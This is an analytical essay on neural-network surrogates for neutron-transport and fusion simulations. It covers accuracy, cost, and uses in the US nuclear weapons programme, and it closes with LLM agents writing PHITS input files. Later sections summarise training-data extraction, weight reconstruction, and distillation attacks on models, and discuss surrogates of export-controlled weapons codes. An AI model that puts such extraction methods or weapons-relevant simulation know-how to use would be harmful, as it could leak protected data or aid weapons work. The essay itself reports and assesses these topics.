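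$$\bar\Sigma=\frac{\int \Sigma(\mathbf r)\,\phi(\mathbf r)\,dV}{\int \phi(\mathbf r)\,dV}$$

The average gives more weight to places where the flux $\phi$ is high. NVIDIA's baseline model predicted $\bar\Sigma$ directly from a few numbers describing the pin. Its second model predicted maps of $\Sigma$ and $\phi$ across the whole pin, then applied the averaging formula. The baseline reached an R² of 0.80 and the map-based model 0.97. R² is the share of the variation between cases that a model accounts for, so the unexplained share fell from 20 to 3 per cent, and the typical error fell by a factor of about 2.6.

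NVIDIA's explanation is that two pins can have similar summary numbers but quite different flux maps. That is plausible, but the comparison changed several things at once. The baseline was a set of decision trees rather than a neural network, and it received less information about the pin. NVIDIA also sells the processors and develops the software used in the example. The article doesn't give the number of training runs or a speed-up.

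The map-based model is a *Fourier neural operator* (FNO). An FNO layer takes a map $v$, breaks it into waves of different lengths, multiplies the longer waves by learned weights, discards the shortest and turns the result back into a map:

$$v_{\text{new}}=\sigma\!\left(Wv+\mathcal F^{-1}\big(R\cdot\mathcal F v\big)\right)$$

Here $\mathcal F$ is the Fourier transform, which breaks its input into waves; $R$ and $W$ contain weights; and $\sigma$ is the activation function, a simple curve that neural networks apply to their sums. A long wave spans the whole map, so material in one corner can influence the predicted flux in the opposite corner after a single layer. This suits neutrons, which travel far between collisions in thin material.

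A *DeepONet* also predicts a field, but it uses two networks. One processes the input, such as the strength of the neutron source at many points, and produces a list of numbers $b_k$. The other takes a location $\mathbf r$ and produces a list $t_k$ of the same length. The predicted flux at that location is

$$\phi(\mathbf r)\approx\sum_k b_k\,t_k(\mathbf r)$$

A user can ask for the flux at any point without computing the whole map. Patel and colleagues cite a DeepONet that estimates neutron flux in real time for a digital twin, a computer model that engineers keep matched to a particular reactor. They also cite a comparison on one-dimensional problems in which an FNO was more accurate than a DeepONet, and both needed well under one per cent of the computing for an ordinary solution.

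*pcNN-SN* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) puts a neural network inside a deterministic code instead of replacing the code. Such a code works across its grid cell by cell, and large cells make it fast but inaccurate. After the code solves each cell, the network multiplies the outgoing neutron flux by correction factors and passes the improved values to the next cell. The code then recalculates the cell's average flux from the balance of neutrons entering, leaving, colliding and appearing, so the correction never creates or destroys neutrons by mistake.

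The network in their three-dimensional tests has two hidden layers of eight units each and about 200 weights, while each of Gonzales and colleagues' models has roughly six million. It describes each cell by ratios, such as cell size relative to the distance a neutron typically travels, so it can work on objects of other sizes and materials. But it can't run without the code around it, whereas an FNO or a DeepONet can run alone.

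### How many queries repay the training runs

A surrogate saves time only if people use it enough. Let $t_c$ be the time for one run of the code and $t_s$ the time for one answer from the surrogate. Building the surrogate takes $T_{\text{data}}$ for the simulations and $T_{\text{train}}$ for the training. For $N$ queries the code needs $N t_c$ and the surrogate needs $T_{\text{data}}+T_{\text{train}}+N t_s$. The two are equal when

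$$N^*=\frac{T_{\text{data}}+T_{\text{train}}}{t_c-t_s}$$

The calculation uses real values from the Lattice problem for the faster of the team's two networks. It assumes that the training simulations run one after another and that every query would otherwise need a full fine-grid run, and it doesn't count people's working time.

- One run of the code takes 13.62 seconds, so 494 training runs take about 6,730 seconds.
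- Training takes 1.57 hours, or about 5,650 seconds.
- One answer from the network takes 0.069 seconds.

Building the surrogate takes about 12,380 seconds in total, and each query saves 13.55 seconds, so it takes about 914 queries to recover that time. Gonzales and colleagues, who had unrounded times, give 917. For Hohlraum they give 781, because each run of the code takes longer, so each query saves more time.

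These totals exclude the runs for checking and testing. Counting all 707 Lattice runs raises the figure to about 1,130. The figure falls to about 420 for a laboratory that already has suitable archived runs and only has to train the network.

The simulation runs needed for training also reduce the real speed-up. The Lattice network is 197 times faster than the code per query, but only about ten times faster over the first 10,000 queries once those runs are counted. For a single query, running the code is faster. Design optimisation and uncertainty studies can need thousands to millions of queries, so the training runs hardly matter. They don't matter at all to someone who receives the finished weights, because somebody else has already done them.

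The break-even point also depends on what the network is compared with. The same code can run on a coarser grid, which takes 1.94 seconds for Hohlraum instead of about 36. Compared with that faster run, the network must answer about 15,300 queries before it saves computing time overall, although its answers are more accurate than the coarse grid's.

### Learning from noisy runs

Simulations accounted for more than half of the outlay in the Lattice example. The share can be far larger for Monte Carlo codes, because a precise answer requires simulating so many neutrons. In *PTNO*, Cao, Deng and colleagues (2026) trained networks on noisy Monte Carlo runs that took little computation and still obtained smooth predictions.

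Their method relies on a property of squared error. A short Monte Carlo run gives $\hat y=y+\zeta$, where $y$ is the precise answer and $\zeta$ is random noise that averages to zero. The expected loss then splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb E\lVert f_\theta(x)-\hat y\rVert^2=\mathbb E\lVert f_\theta(x)-y\rVert^2+\mathbb E\lVert\zeta\rVert^2$$

The second part does not depend on the weights, so noise in the answers raises the loss without changing which weights minimise it. This requires enough different cases for the errors to cancel.

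Taking logarithms of noisy results biases their average. If the correct value is 10 and two runs of the same case give 1 and 19, their average is correct, but averaging their logarithms and converting back gives about 4.4. Patel and colleagues could use logarithms safely because their deterministic code has no random noise. Cao and colleagues kept the flux on its ordinary scale, forced the network's output to be positive, and divided each error by the network's prediction so that errors in low-flux regions would count.

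They applied the method to the neutron flux in a family of spherical tokamaks, which are compact fusion reactors that confine hot plasma with magnets, and in EU-DEMO, the planned European demonstration fusion power plant. The training data covered 400,000 spherical tokamak configurations, simulated with 100,000 neutrons each, and 100,000 EU-DEMO configurations, simulated with 500,000 neutrons each. A precise run of one EU-DEMO configuration typically took 6,130 hours of processor-core time. Training on precise runs was not feasible because running all 100,000 configurations would have taken more than 600 million core-hours.

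The EU-DEMO network produces a result in about a second on an ordinary server processor. A precise Monte Carlo run on the same grid takes about 12,000 times as much computing. A fairer comparison is with a Monte Carlo run that stops once it is as accurate as the network. That run takes about 1,600 times as much computing as the network, even with the standard methods for steering neutrons towards places of interest.

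### Results on unseen cases

| Work | Task | Training set | Error on unseen cases | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues | Neutron flux in two dimensions | About 820 uniform or 1,640 mixed-material cases | 0.45–0.85% of the flux | About 1 millisecond on a GPU; the code takes 1.4–22 seconds on a CPU |
| Gonzales and colleagues | Lattice | 494 runs | 0.28–1.06% of total absorption | 90–197 times faster |
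| Gonzales and colleagues | Hohlraum | 592 runs | 0.28–0.62% of absorption for the best network, up to 15.6% for the other design | 260–639 times faster |
| Cao and colleagues | Neutron flux in two fusion reactors | 400,000 and 100,000 noisy runs | 4.5% and 8.4% of the logarithm of the flux | 10,000–100,000 times faster than precise runs |
| Liu and colleagues | Correcting a coarse grid in three dimensions | Fine-grid simulation of a smaller cube | 0.23% of the flux | 65% less time than a finer grid |
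| NVIDIA | Average cross section of a fuel pin | Not stated | R² of 0.97, against 0.80 for the baseline | Not stated |

The errors in the table measure different things. An 8.4 per cent error in a logarithm can mean a large error in the flux itself. If the base-ten logarithm of the flux is 5, the error is 0.42, and the flux is wrong by a factor of 2.6. That may be accurate enough to choose between shielding layouts, but not to certify one. Cao and colleagues scored the EU-DEMO network only on the 45.4 per cent of the grid where their precise runs had measured a flux. They call the tokamak result provisional because they used the same configurations to select the network and to test it.

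The reported speeds also need careful comparison, because Patel and colleagues timed their network and their code on different hardware. They declined to combine the two figures into one speed-up. Their code slows down when neutrons scatter many times before being absorbed, while the network takes the same time for every case, so the network saves the most time on high-scattering problems. On Lattice, the faster network is only about three times as fast as a coarse-grid run. Its main advantage is accuracy, with an error in total absorption of 1.06 per cent against 6.6 per cent for the coarse run.

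Liu and colleagues compared their method with a finer grid, the alternative an engineer would consider. The network-assisted code took 3.3 seconds and had an error of 0.23 per cent, while the ordinary code on cells half as wide took 9.5 seconds and had an error of 0.38 per cent. These times exclude training, but one trained network also worked for a cube with edges twice as long and somewhat different materials.

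In the Hohlraum tests, accuracy depended heavily on the design of the network. Gonzales and colleagues trained two designs of almost equal size on the same runs. One, which groups cells in a similar physical state and exchanges information between the groups, predicted absorption in the central capsule to within 0.62 per cent. The other, which passes information between neighbouring cells, was wrong by at least 10.5 per cent, no better than the coarse-grid run. Adding position information improved the first design and made the second worse. Both were less accurate on a coarser grid than the one used in training. Someone with a good set of simulation runs therefore still needs skill, or many attempts, to build a good surrogate from them.

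The experiments show that a few hundred to a few thousand precise runs, or many more runs that each take little computing, can yield a fast and fairly accurate substitute for a code on a well-defined family of problems. Most of the problems were simple. Patel, Gonzales and Liu, each with colleagues, treated neutrons or other particles as having a single energy, and NVIDIA modelled one pin of a core. Patel and colleagues write that their networks are limited to the kinds of case in the training data and do not replace the code.

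### Predicting fusion ignition

A surrogate trained only on simulations cannot be more realistic than the code that produced them. Physicists at Livermore tried to get past this limit by adding measurements. In *Deep learning for physics*, a 2018 conference abstract, Spears described a plan to train a network on simulations of laser fusion, with extra terms in the loss that penalise physically impossible outputs. The team would then adjust the network with experimental data and estimate how uncertain its predictions are.

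The best-known result is a forecast of the December 2022 shot at the National Ignition Facility, whose yield HYDRA's developers also predicted. The laser delivered 2.1 megajoules and the fuel released 3.15 megajoules. *Predicting fusion ignition at the National Ignition Facility with physics-informed deep learning* (Spears, Brandon and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science*, describes the forecast. The Livermore laboratory (LLNL) says it made the forecast some days before the shot.

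Two laser shots with the same design can turn out differently, because no two targets are identical and the laser varies slightly. A forecast therefore has to be a probability. In general form,

$$P(\text{ignition})=\int P(\text{ignition}\mid d,z)\;p(z\mid\text{past shots})\;dz$$

where $d$ is the design and $z$ stands for everything the physicists cannot control or measure exactly. Past experiments show which values of $z$ are realistic. The forecaster draws many such values, predicts the outcome for each and counts how often the fuel ignites. Running a full fusion code for every draw would take far too long, and this is where a surrogate is useful.

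Published accounts differ on the predicted probability of ignition. Gizmodo's *Scientists Taught AI to Predict Nuclear Fusion Success* puts it at 74 per cent. *Predicting fusion ignition*, a talk announcement from Imperial College London, puts it at around 50 per cent a week before the experiment, much higher than for any earlier design. The team may have refined the calculation or defined ignition in more than one way, but neither account explains the difference.

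One shot cannot show which forecast was better, because a success is only about one and a half times as likely under a 74 per cent forecast as under a 50 per cent one. To test the method properly, the laboratory would need to make a series of forecasts in advance and count how often shots with a given probability succeed. The forecast is still stronger evidence than a benchmark score in one respect, because the experiment's result could have contradicted it.

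This is the closest published civil example to what weapons scientists would want from a surrogate, since they too have elaborate codes and a limited set of past experiments. *Machine Learning Enabled Quantitative Prediction* (Kustowski, Gaffney and colleagues, 2023), a set of slides by members of the same team, lists stockpile stewardship among the uses of ignition, alongside clean energy and basic science. A model trained this way also contains information from experiments, because its weights depend on their results as well as on the code.

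### Surrogates in the weapons programme

NNSA, the US nuclear weapons agency, says it already uses surrogates in its work on nuclear weapons. The Department of Energy's national security web page, *AI*, states that AI surrogates are "dramatically speeding up" the simulations that support the stockpile, allowing more thorough analysis and better design optimisation. It says the work includes digital twins of existing weapons to predict ageing and faults.

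The page gives no code, task, error or speed-up, so outsiders cannot check the claim. It is still plausible, because civil researchers have achieved large speed-ups with a few hundred simulation runs, and the weapons laboratories have faster computers and decades of simulations. The accuracy of a weapons surrogate is harder to judge because only people with clearances can compare it with the original code or with past nuclear tests, whereas anyone can rerun a civil project's code and compare the results.

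NNSA's stated AI strategy covers much more than surrogates. The agency says AI tools are improving the analysis of data that could reveal secret nuclear work abroad. It is more cautious about making weapons, saying that it is "exploring" the use of AI throughout a weapon's life, from new materials through design and manufacture to inspection in service, and that it "may be possible" to field a new weapon much sooner.

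LLNL publicly describes the Vidya project, which since 2019 has brought together several machine-learning efforts funded by NNSA's weapons simulation programme. Its aims include making design work more efficient, supporting decisions about the stockpile, making better use of sparse data, and developing machine learning that people can validate and explain. LLNL's description does not include any results.

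The newest part of the strategy is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025 to connect the national laboratories' supercomputers, data and AI systems. In *This Is Not Your Father's Nuclear Flight Test Vehicle*, NNSA administrator Williams (2026) writes that the platform will use classified data and that its planned uses include improving warhead designs, finding new materials and speeding up production. He cites one achievement, Aires Tide, as proof of the approach.

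### Aires Tide

Aires Tide is a cone-shaped test vehicle that measures the heat and vibration a nuclear weapon would undergo on the way to its target. NNSA (2026) announced it in June 2026 and called it the first tangible demonstration of the Genesis Mission.

According to Sandia National Laboratories' *Aires Tide, a new concept for fast-tracked flight tests*, AI tools helped design the vehicle's internal shape and structure, decide where to put sensors and power connections, and improve its resistance to heat and stress. The team then 3D-printed the 11-foot shell in less than six days.

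All of this concerned the vehicle. LLNL also says it contributed "AI-enabled payload optimization", but doesn't say what the payload was. Sandia's account mentions sensors, which test vehicles normally carry. None of the laboratories describes any AI work on the nuclear parts of a warhead.

Their accounts also do not mention a trained surrogate. In SIGNAL Media's *Turning the Tide in AI Mechanical Engineering*, Sandia's project lead, Daniel Turner, explains that the team connected an AI system to its existing simulation tools. An engineer might ask for a structure that holds the payload in a certain place without overheating, and the AI would run the simulations, compare the results and offer several options. Williams identifies the system as a commercial frontier model on classified computers. Aires Tide therefore uses a general-purpose model to operate simulation codes, and it provides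 no evidence about networks that replace them.

In May 2026, the team dropped two smaller versions from a balloon at about 32,000 feet over an army test range in Utah and recovered one. Sensors recorded shock and vibration. NNSA calls both flights successful. They show that the small vehicles could fly and collect data, but a balloon drop is much gentler than the flight of a real weapon, and the full-size vehicle went on display in Washington.

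The reported savings are the programme's own claims. NNSA says the product was 15 times cheaper and seven times faster to develop than with traditional manufacturing. Sandia says the work took five months instead of about two years, which is nearly five times faster. NNSA may have compared a narrower part of the work. Turner says the laboratory has cost and time data for such comparisons, but none of the accounts includes them. The accounts also do not separate the effect of AI from that of 3D printing, and printing seven nested pieces at once would have saved time whether or not AI designed them.

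Sandia describes Aires Tide as a concept demonstrator that is not for production, but suggests that the same methods could one day produce new weapons more cheaply. This is a reasonable hope for a weapon's outer structure, because engineers can check the structure in wind tunnels and drop tests, as they did here. They cannot check a new nuclear explosive by detonating it, because the United States no longer carries out nuclear tests.

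## What a trained surrogate retains of the code behind it

A trained surrogate can be a very small file. Patel and colleagues' neutron-flux network has about 1.36 million weights, which take up roughly 5 megabytes at the usual four bytes each. Such a file is not a compressed form of the physics, since the transport equation fits on one line.

The network compresses the simulation code's results. The 494 training runs for Lattice, the toy reactor assembly that Gonzales and colleagues used, produced about 40 million cell values, and each of their networks has about six million weights. The network reproduces the original values only approximately, but it also gives values for cases that nobody ran.

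### Four files compared

Suppose an engineer receives one of four files: the source of a simulation code, the compiled program, a table of results from past runs, or a surrogate trained on that table.

| What the engineer can do | Source code | Compiled program | Table of results | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the equations and approximations | Yes | Only what the manual describes | No | No |
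| Change the physics | Yes | Only through the program's options | No | No |
| Study a new kind of problem | Yes | Yes, if the options allow it | No | Usually not |
| Get an answer for a case nobody ran | Yes, by running it | Yes, by running it | Only by estimating from nearby cases | Yes, almost at once, within the training range |
| Work without nuclear data or an input file | No | No | Yes | Yes |
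| See which cases the maker ran | No | No | Yes | Not directly |

In the Wen Ho Lee case, Younger valued the source code for its approximations. A code's approximations affect every output of its surrogate, but the surrogate's weights do not contain them in explicit form.

The surrogate is the easiest of the four to use. Its holder needs no nuclear data and no skill in writing input files, because the maker supplied both for every training run. But it retains almost none of the code's options. Patel and colleagues' networks work only for neutrons of a single energy in a flat square region without fission. In the cases with one uniform material, scattering accounts for 30 to 95 per cent of collisions. In ordinary water it accounts for about 99 per cent of slow-neutron collisions, so even a tank of water is outside the training range. Someone with an ordinary transport code would only have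 to edit the input file to model the tank. When physicists revise a cross section, the user of a code replaces a data file, while the maker of a surrogate has to repeat the runs and the training.

### Interpolation and extrapolation

Interpolation is estimating a value between known cases, and extrapolation is estimating one beyond them. A shielding wall shows the difference. If the wall's thickness is $x$ times the average distance a neutron travels before a collision, then out of 1,000 neutrons that strike it head-on, $1000\,e^{-x}$ pass through without colliding. An engineer might run a code for thicknesses of 1, 2 and 3, then draw the simplest smooth curve through the three results, which is about $747-453x+73.5x^2$.

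| Thickness | Correct number | Fitted curve | |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 223 | 233 | Interpolation |
| 2.5 | 82 | 74 | Interpolation |
| 4 | 18 | 111 | Extrapolation |
| 5 | 7 | 320 | Extrapolation |

The curve is wrong by 10 per cent or less between the three known cases, but by a factor of 47 at a thickness of 5. It also wrongly implies that a thicker wall lets more neutrons through, and the three results were not enough to rule out these errors. An engineer who knew that each extra unit of thickness removes the same fraction of neutrons could have predicted the result for a wall of any thickness from a single run.

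A neural network would go wrong differently from this curve, but for the same reason: training adjusts its answers only where there are examples. *Diagnosing Failure Modes of Neural Operators Across Diverse PDE Families* (Shikhman, 2026) measured the effect by training 750 networks, 50 for each combination of three designs and five equations, and testing them under changed conditions. The designs were the Fourier neural operator (FNO), a DeepONet and a convolutional neural operator, which combines information from neighbouring points at several scales. The FNO was the most accurate inside the training range for all five equations, but often not in the stress tests. On the Poisson equation, which describes electric fields among other things, it was the least robust to disturbed inputs and to a change of grid. The convolutional design was the most stable on that equation, although it was the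 least accurate inside the training range.

Shikhman's main measure divides the worst error under stress by the error inside the range, so it is biased towards networks that were poor to start with. A network whose error rises from 1 to 5 per cent scores worse than one whose error rises from 10 to 20 per cent, even though it is still more accurate. Also, none of the five equations describes neutron transport. The general finding that a good score on ordinary test cases does not show how a network will behave elsewhere is still sound.

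All three designs struggled when they predicted a fluid flow one short step at a time and used each prediction as the input for the next. Shikhman gives an upper limit on the error after $m$ steps:

$$\text{error}\le\varepsilon\,(1+L+L^2+\dots+L^{m-1})$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the largest error the network makes in one step, and $L$ is the largest factor by which a step can multiply an existing error. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.1 per cent, the limit on the total error after 100 steps is 10 per cent if $L$ is 1, but 261 per cent if $L$ is 1.05. Hydrodynamics codes advance in many small steps, so a surrogate that imitates them step by step can build up error in this way, while one that predicts the final state directly avoids the problem.

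A network usually gives no sign that a problem is outside the range it was trained on. In *One Operator to Rule Them All?* (2026), Shikhman gradually moved the boundary conditions away from those used in training. The error grew smoothly, with no sudden failure that would alert a user.

Surrogates sometimes remain accurate outside the range of their training data. *AI/ML Surrogate-Accelerated Learning and Inference in Nuclear Data Problems*, a set of Los Alamos slides (Khatiwada, 2026), describes a surrogate for a program that calculates how nuclei react to gamma rays. The surrogate runs 2.5 million times faster than the program, and its errors on some cases outside the training range were about as small as those inside. The slides do not state how far outside the range those cases were. The training range is therefore a guide to where a surrogate is reliable, rather than a strict limit.

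### Putting the equations back

Researchers have extended the range of problems that networks can solve by giving them the governing equations again. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization for Neural Physics Solvers* (Wei, Ooi and colleagues, 2026) presents NOVA, a method that recalculates a network's last layer for each new problem so that its answer fits the known equation, without new simulation runs. NOVA also searches for network designs that adapt well to this recalculation. On problems outside the training range, its errors were 5 to 150 times smaller than those of networks trained on data alone. In a test on chemical patterns, its typical error rose only from 0.0029 to 0.0046 when the network was given an unfamiliar kind of starting pattern, while the errors of an FNO grew by orders of magnitude.

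Cheng, Sahadath and colleagues (2025), in *MD-PNOP*, did something similar for neutron transport. They trained networks on 1,000 neutron sources in a single material. To handle another material, they treat the difference between the two as an additional source. If $\mathcal L(p)$ stands for the transport equation with material $p$, and $p^*$ is the material used in training, then

$$\mathcal L(p)\,u=S\quad\text{becomes}\quad\mathcal L(p^*)\,u=S-\big[\mathcal L(p)-\mathcal L(p^*)\big]u$$

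The unknown $u$ is now on both sides, so the method starts with a guess, calculates the right-hand side, uses the network to solve the left, and repeats. As a one-number example, suppose a network can solve only $u=S$, and the problem is $1.2u=1$, which can be rewritten as $u=1-0.2u$. Starting from 1, the steps give 0.8, 0.84 and 0.832, approaching the correct 0.833. For $2.5u=1$, the same steps give −0.5, 1.75 and −1.625, which get steadily worse. The method therefore suits moderate changes of material.

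Cheng and colleagues then give the network's output to an ordinary transport code as a starting guess, so the code still produces the final result. This roughly halves the computing time, a modest gain compared with that of surrogates used alone.

Both methods require information that the surrogate doesn't contain. This is no obstacle for neutron transport, because the equation is in textbooks and OpenMC is free. The methods would be harder to apply to a weapons code, since someone with only the surrogate would lack the classified approximations and material data.

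### Searching for a design

When the task is to find the best of a huge number of possible layouts, a surrogate can be more useful than the code it imitates, partly because it is faster. Khatiwada gives an example from reactor calculations, a search for the best way to divide neutron energies into groups. The search would have taken more than 1,000 days with the transport code alone. With a surrogate, collecting the training data took 16 days and running the search took less than a day. Khatiwada concludes that speed matters because it makes previously infeasible work possible.

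The other advantage is that neural networks are differentiable, so a computer can calculate the slope for each input, meaning how the output would respond to a small change in it. Suppose a layout has 1,000 adjustable features. With an ordinary code, a designer could look for improvements by altering each feature in turn, which takes 1,001 runs for one round of improvement. With a network, a single backward calculation gives all 1,000 slopes and takes about as much computation as a few predictions. Altering features one at a time is even less practical with a Monte Carlo code, because statistical noise can hide the effect of a small change. Programmers can build slope calculations into some codes, but a neural network has them from the start because training depends on them.

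*Gradient-based optimization of nuclear criticality experiments using neural surrogate eigenvalue sensitivities* (Savage, Burnett and Price, 2026) uses both advantages to design benchmark experiments. Some new reactors need fuel with more uranium-235 than usual, and regulators will want proof that it cannot start a chain reaction in transit. Few existing experiments resemble one candidate transport cask closely enough to validate the calculations. Resemblance is usually measured on a scale that runs up to 1, and specialists generally look for at least 0.9. The score is high when errors in the nuclear data would affect k in the same way in the experiment and the cask.

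The team ran OpenMC on thousands of randomly generated layouts and trained a network to predict how strongly k depends on the nuclear data in each. A search program then started from 500 random layouts and used the network's gradients to make them resemble the cask more closely. The team recalculated the best candidates in OpenMC, and the chosen designs scored 0.98, 0.81 and 0.93 for three conditions of the cask. An earlier search of existing experiments had found none above 0.8 for the third condition.

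Savage and colleagues call this a proof of concept. The search ignored cost, whether anyone could build the designs, and whether they would sustain a chain reaction, which a real experiment of this type must do. The network's average error was about 3.5 times higher on regular shapes than on the irregular ones it was trained on.

The final OpenMC check was essential because a search for high scores tends to find layouts that the network overrates. The network had predicted 0.85 for the design that scored 0.81 in OpenMC. Someone with a surrogate but no code could run the same search, but would not know which of the winning designs were real improvements.

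### Recovering training data

A trained model may also reveal something about its training data. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) distinguishes memorization from extraction, which people often confuse. A model has *memorized* a piece of training data if its weights store that piece in some form. *Extraction* means getting the model to reproduce it. Cooper and colleagues extracted an entire book of more than 300 pages from Llama 3.1 70B, a language model whose weights anyone can download.

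Researchers normally require a match of about 37 words before they count it as extraction, because shorter matches can be coincidence. Even a long match may not be enough, since a capable model can sometimes reproduce text it was never trained on. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) therefore compares a model's success on training text with its success on similar text outside the training set. This problem is worse for surrogates. A good surrogate gives nearly the same answer as the code for every case in its range, so a correct answer is no evidence that the case was in the training set.

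The closest scientific parallel is in drug research, where *Publishing Neural Networks in Drug Discovery Might Compromise Training Data Privacy* (2024) tested networks that predict the properties of molecules. The researchers could confidently identify some of the training molecules from the networks' outputs alone. Their method can confirm a guess that a particular molecule was used in training, but it cannot produce unknown molecules, and it requires data similar to the training set. Networks that represent molecules as graphs of connected atoms revealed the least about their training data.

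With the weights in hand, recovery can go much further. Iurada, Bombari and colleagues (2025), in *A Law of Data Reconstruction for Random Features (and Beyond)*, found that the whole training set becomes recoverable when

$$p\gg d\times n$$

where $p$ is the number of weights, $n$ the number of training examples and $d$ the number of values that describe each one. They demonstrated this on 100 small photographs of 3,072 values each, which makes $d\times n$ about 307,000.

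It is unclear what this rule implies for a physics surrogate. Each Lattice run depends on only two chosen inputs, so the 494 training runs amount to 988 numbers, and the network has about 6,000 times as many weights. But if each run is described by its full map of 80,000 cells, $d\times n$ is about 40 million and the network is too small. Neither count is conclusive, because the theorem covers a simplified type of network and assumes that each example has many independent values.

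Nobody appears to have published a test of recovering training data from a physics surrogate. Anyone who can use the surrogate can already get close approximations of the results it was trained on. By recovering training data, an attacker might also learn which cases the maker ran. That would seldom matter for a civil reactor study, but the cases in a classified set could show which designs interested the people who chose them.

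### Copying a model from its answers

Someone who can only send questions to a model can still train another model on the answers. This is called distillation, and companies routinely use it to make smaller versions of their own models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with the company's Claude models. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), from the American agencies NSA, CISA and FBI, makes a similar accusation against six companies. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that new defences cut the amount of data collected by around 90 to 99 per cent.

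A copy of this kind is rarely exact. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes a copy that does the task well from one that matches the original on every possible input, mistakes included. It argues that training a copy on the original's answers cannot produce an exact match. Calculating the weights directly can, but so far only for small networks. *Data Augmentation Techniques to Reverse-Engineer Neural Network Weights from Input-Output Queries* (2025) reports reconstructing a network with 512 hidden units but running out of memory at 1,024.

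There seems to be no published case of anyone copying a physics surrogate without permission. Copying one would probably be much easier than copying a chatbot, because a surrogate is itself a copy, trained on a code's answers. In about 34 seconds, the Lattice network could produce 494 answers, the number that was enough to train it. A copy of a surrogate would have the surrogate's errors and some of its own, and it would be no more reliable outside the training range.

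### When surrogates give the same answers

Two laboratories might each train a surrogate to calculate k for civil spent-fuel casks, one using the open-source OpenMC and the other using the export-controlled MCNP. If the surrogates' answers agree to within a tenth of a per cent across the whole training range, should governments treat the two surrogates alike?

The MCNP and OpenMC surrogates should be treated alike if the standard is what a holder can do with them. Anyone with the OpenMC surrogate can already calculate everything the MCNP surrogate can, so the MCNP surrogate fails the counterfactual test for a weapons-design asset. Both model only fuel at rest, and the MCNP surrogate does not contain the features that set MCNP apart.

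MCNP has a longer record of checks against experiment than OpenMC, so its surrogate deserves more trust even when the two surrogates give the same numbers. But once somebody publishes a comparison showing that they agree, users can trust the OpenMC surrogate nearly as much. Whoever trained a surrogate on MCNP may also have broken its licence, which is a good reason to penalise them but does not make the file more dangerous.

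Suppose a weapons laboratory trains a third surrogate on classified runs. If the runs cover weapons conditions, there is no puzzle, because this surrogate can predict results that the other two cannot. The case is difficult if the classified runs cover the same civil casks and the surrogates' predictions again agree.

Matching answers are weaker evidence here that the files are equivalent. Inspectors can compare the surrogates only on the inputs they think to test, and two networks that agree inside the range may differ outside it. The weights might also store details of the secret runs that ordinary use would not reveal. Even if neither were true, someone who learned that a surrogate came from a weapons code, and that a public one agrees with it, could infer that the public answers match the weapons laboratory's. For much the same reason, the Department of Energy forbids cleared staff to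 comment on suspected secrets in public sources.

Identical behaviour is therefore a good reason to treat the two civil surrogates alike, because anything the MCNP weights might retain concerns ordinary casks. It is not enough reason to treat the surrogate trained on classified runs the same way, at least until researchers can show what a surrogate's weights retain.

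## General-purpose AI models that explain, write and run simulation codes

A surrogate handles one family of physical problems. One trained on spent-fuel casks can return k for a new cask almost at once, but it cannot explain the result or deal with a reactor core. A general-purpose model such as ChatGPT or Claude can explain what k means, write an input file for OpenMC, interpret the output, write a new program if OpenMC does not suit the problem, and train a surrogate.

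General-purpose AI models usually need a simulation code to get reliable numbers. *URSA*, by Los Alamos scientists Grosskopf, DeBardeleben and colleagues (2025), says that a language model is unlikely to find a good fusion design by reasoning alone. Researchers therefore connect the model to software so that it can run commands, read the results and try again. A model used this way is called an agent. Its answers depend on the code it runs and on whether it has described the problem correctly.

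### Writing input files

*PHITSBench* (Ji and Boriskina, 2026) tests how well OpenAI's GPT-5.4 prepares calculations for PHITS, a Monte Carlo code for shielding, accelerators and medical physics. Ji and Boriskina chose PHITS partly because its program, manual and examples are not widely available on the web, so the model could not rely on having been trained on them.

The test had 282 tasks. In some, the model had to change a working input file, for example by replacing a material. In others it had to repair a broken file with the help of PHITS's error message. In the hardest, it received only a description in ordinary English and had to write the whole file. Ji and Boriskina then ran each file and scored it. For the hardest tasks the formula was

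$$\text{score}=0.5\,E+0.5\,F$$

Here $E$ is 1 if PHITS runs without errors and produces all the expected output, and 0 otherwise. $F$ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the results match those of a reference calculation. A pass required a score of 0.95, so a file that ran also needed an $F$ of at least 0.9.

| Help given to the model | Edit a file (65 tasks) | Repair a file (131 tasks) | Write a whole file (86 tasks) |
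|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 70% | 0% |
| PHITS manual | 92% | 84% | 33% |
| Manual and catalogue of rules | 95% | 89% | 57% |
| The same, as a purpose-built agent | Not tested | Not tested | 66% |
| The same, as OpenAI's Codex coding agent | Not tested | Not tested | 73% |

The catalogue lists valid keywords, default values and settings that depend on one another. A language model extracted most of it from the PHITS source code, and an expert corrected and expanded it. Adding the catalogue raised the number of whole files that passed from 28 to 49, while letting the model reason for longer added only three more, so the model evidently lacked information about PHITS more than time to reason. The catalogue may suit these tasks unusually well, though, because its makers checked it against the same example library that supplied the tasks.

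The purpose-built agent failed 29 of the hardest tasks, and in 25 of those PHITS ran normally. Most of the mistakes were in the tallies, the quantities that the user asks the program to report. In one case the task was to calculate a particle current per unit of energy, but the agent left out the division by energy, so PHITS correctly calculated the wrong quantity. An experienced user might notice the mistake, but a beginner would probably accept the number.

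Ji and Boriskina also gave the Codex agent four textbook problems from outside the test. Three results matched reference data. The fourth, for gamma rays passing through lead, was about 14 per cent too low because the agent's tally included scattered rays. OpenAI has since released stronger models, so current success rates are probably higher.

Similar work covers reactor safety codes. *AutoSAM* (2026) presents an agent that prepares input files for SAM, a program that calculates how heat and coolant move through advanced reactors. An analyst can spend days or weeks extracting the numbers for one model from design documents, and a mistake can make a reactor's safety margin look larger than it is.

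Running the files, as Ji and Boriskina did, tests them much more strictly than reading them does. In *Exploring the Capabilities of the Frontier Large Language Models for Nuclear Energy* (2025), one team asked ChatGPT to plan a simulation combining several kinds of reactor physics. ChatGPT wrote what the team called a plausible Python program, then more code to connect a chemistry program. But the PHITS files that GPT-5.4 wrote without a manual were also plausible, and all 86 failed.

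### Agents that run fusion simulations

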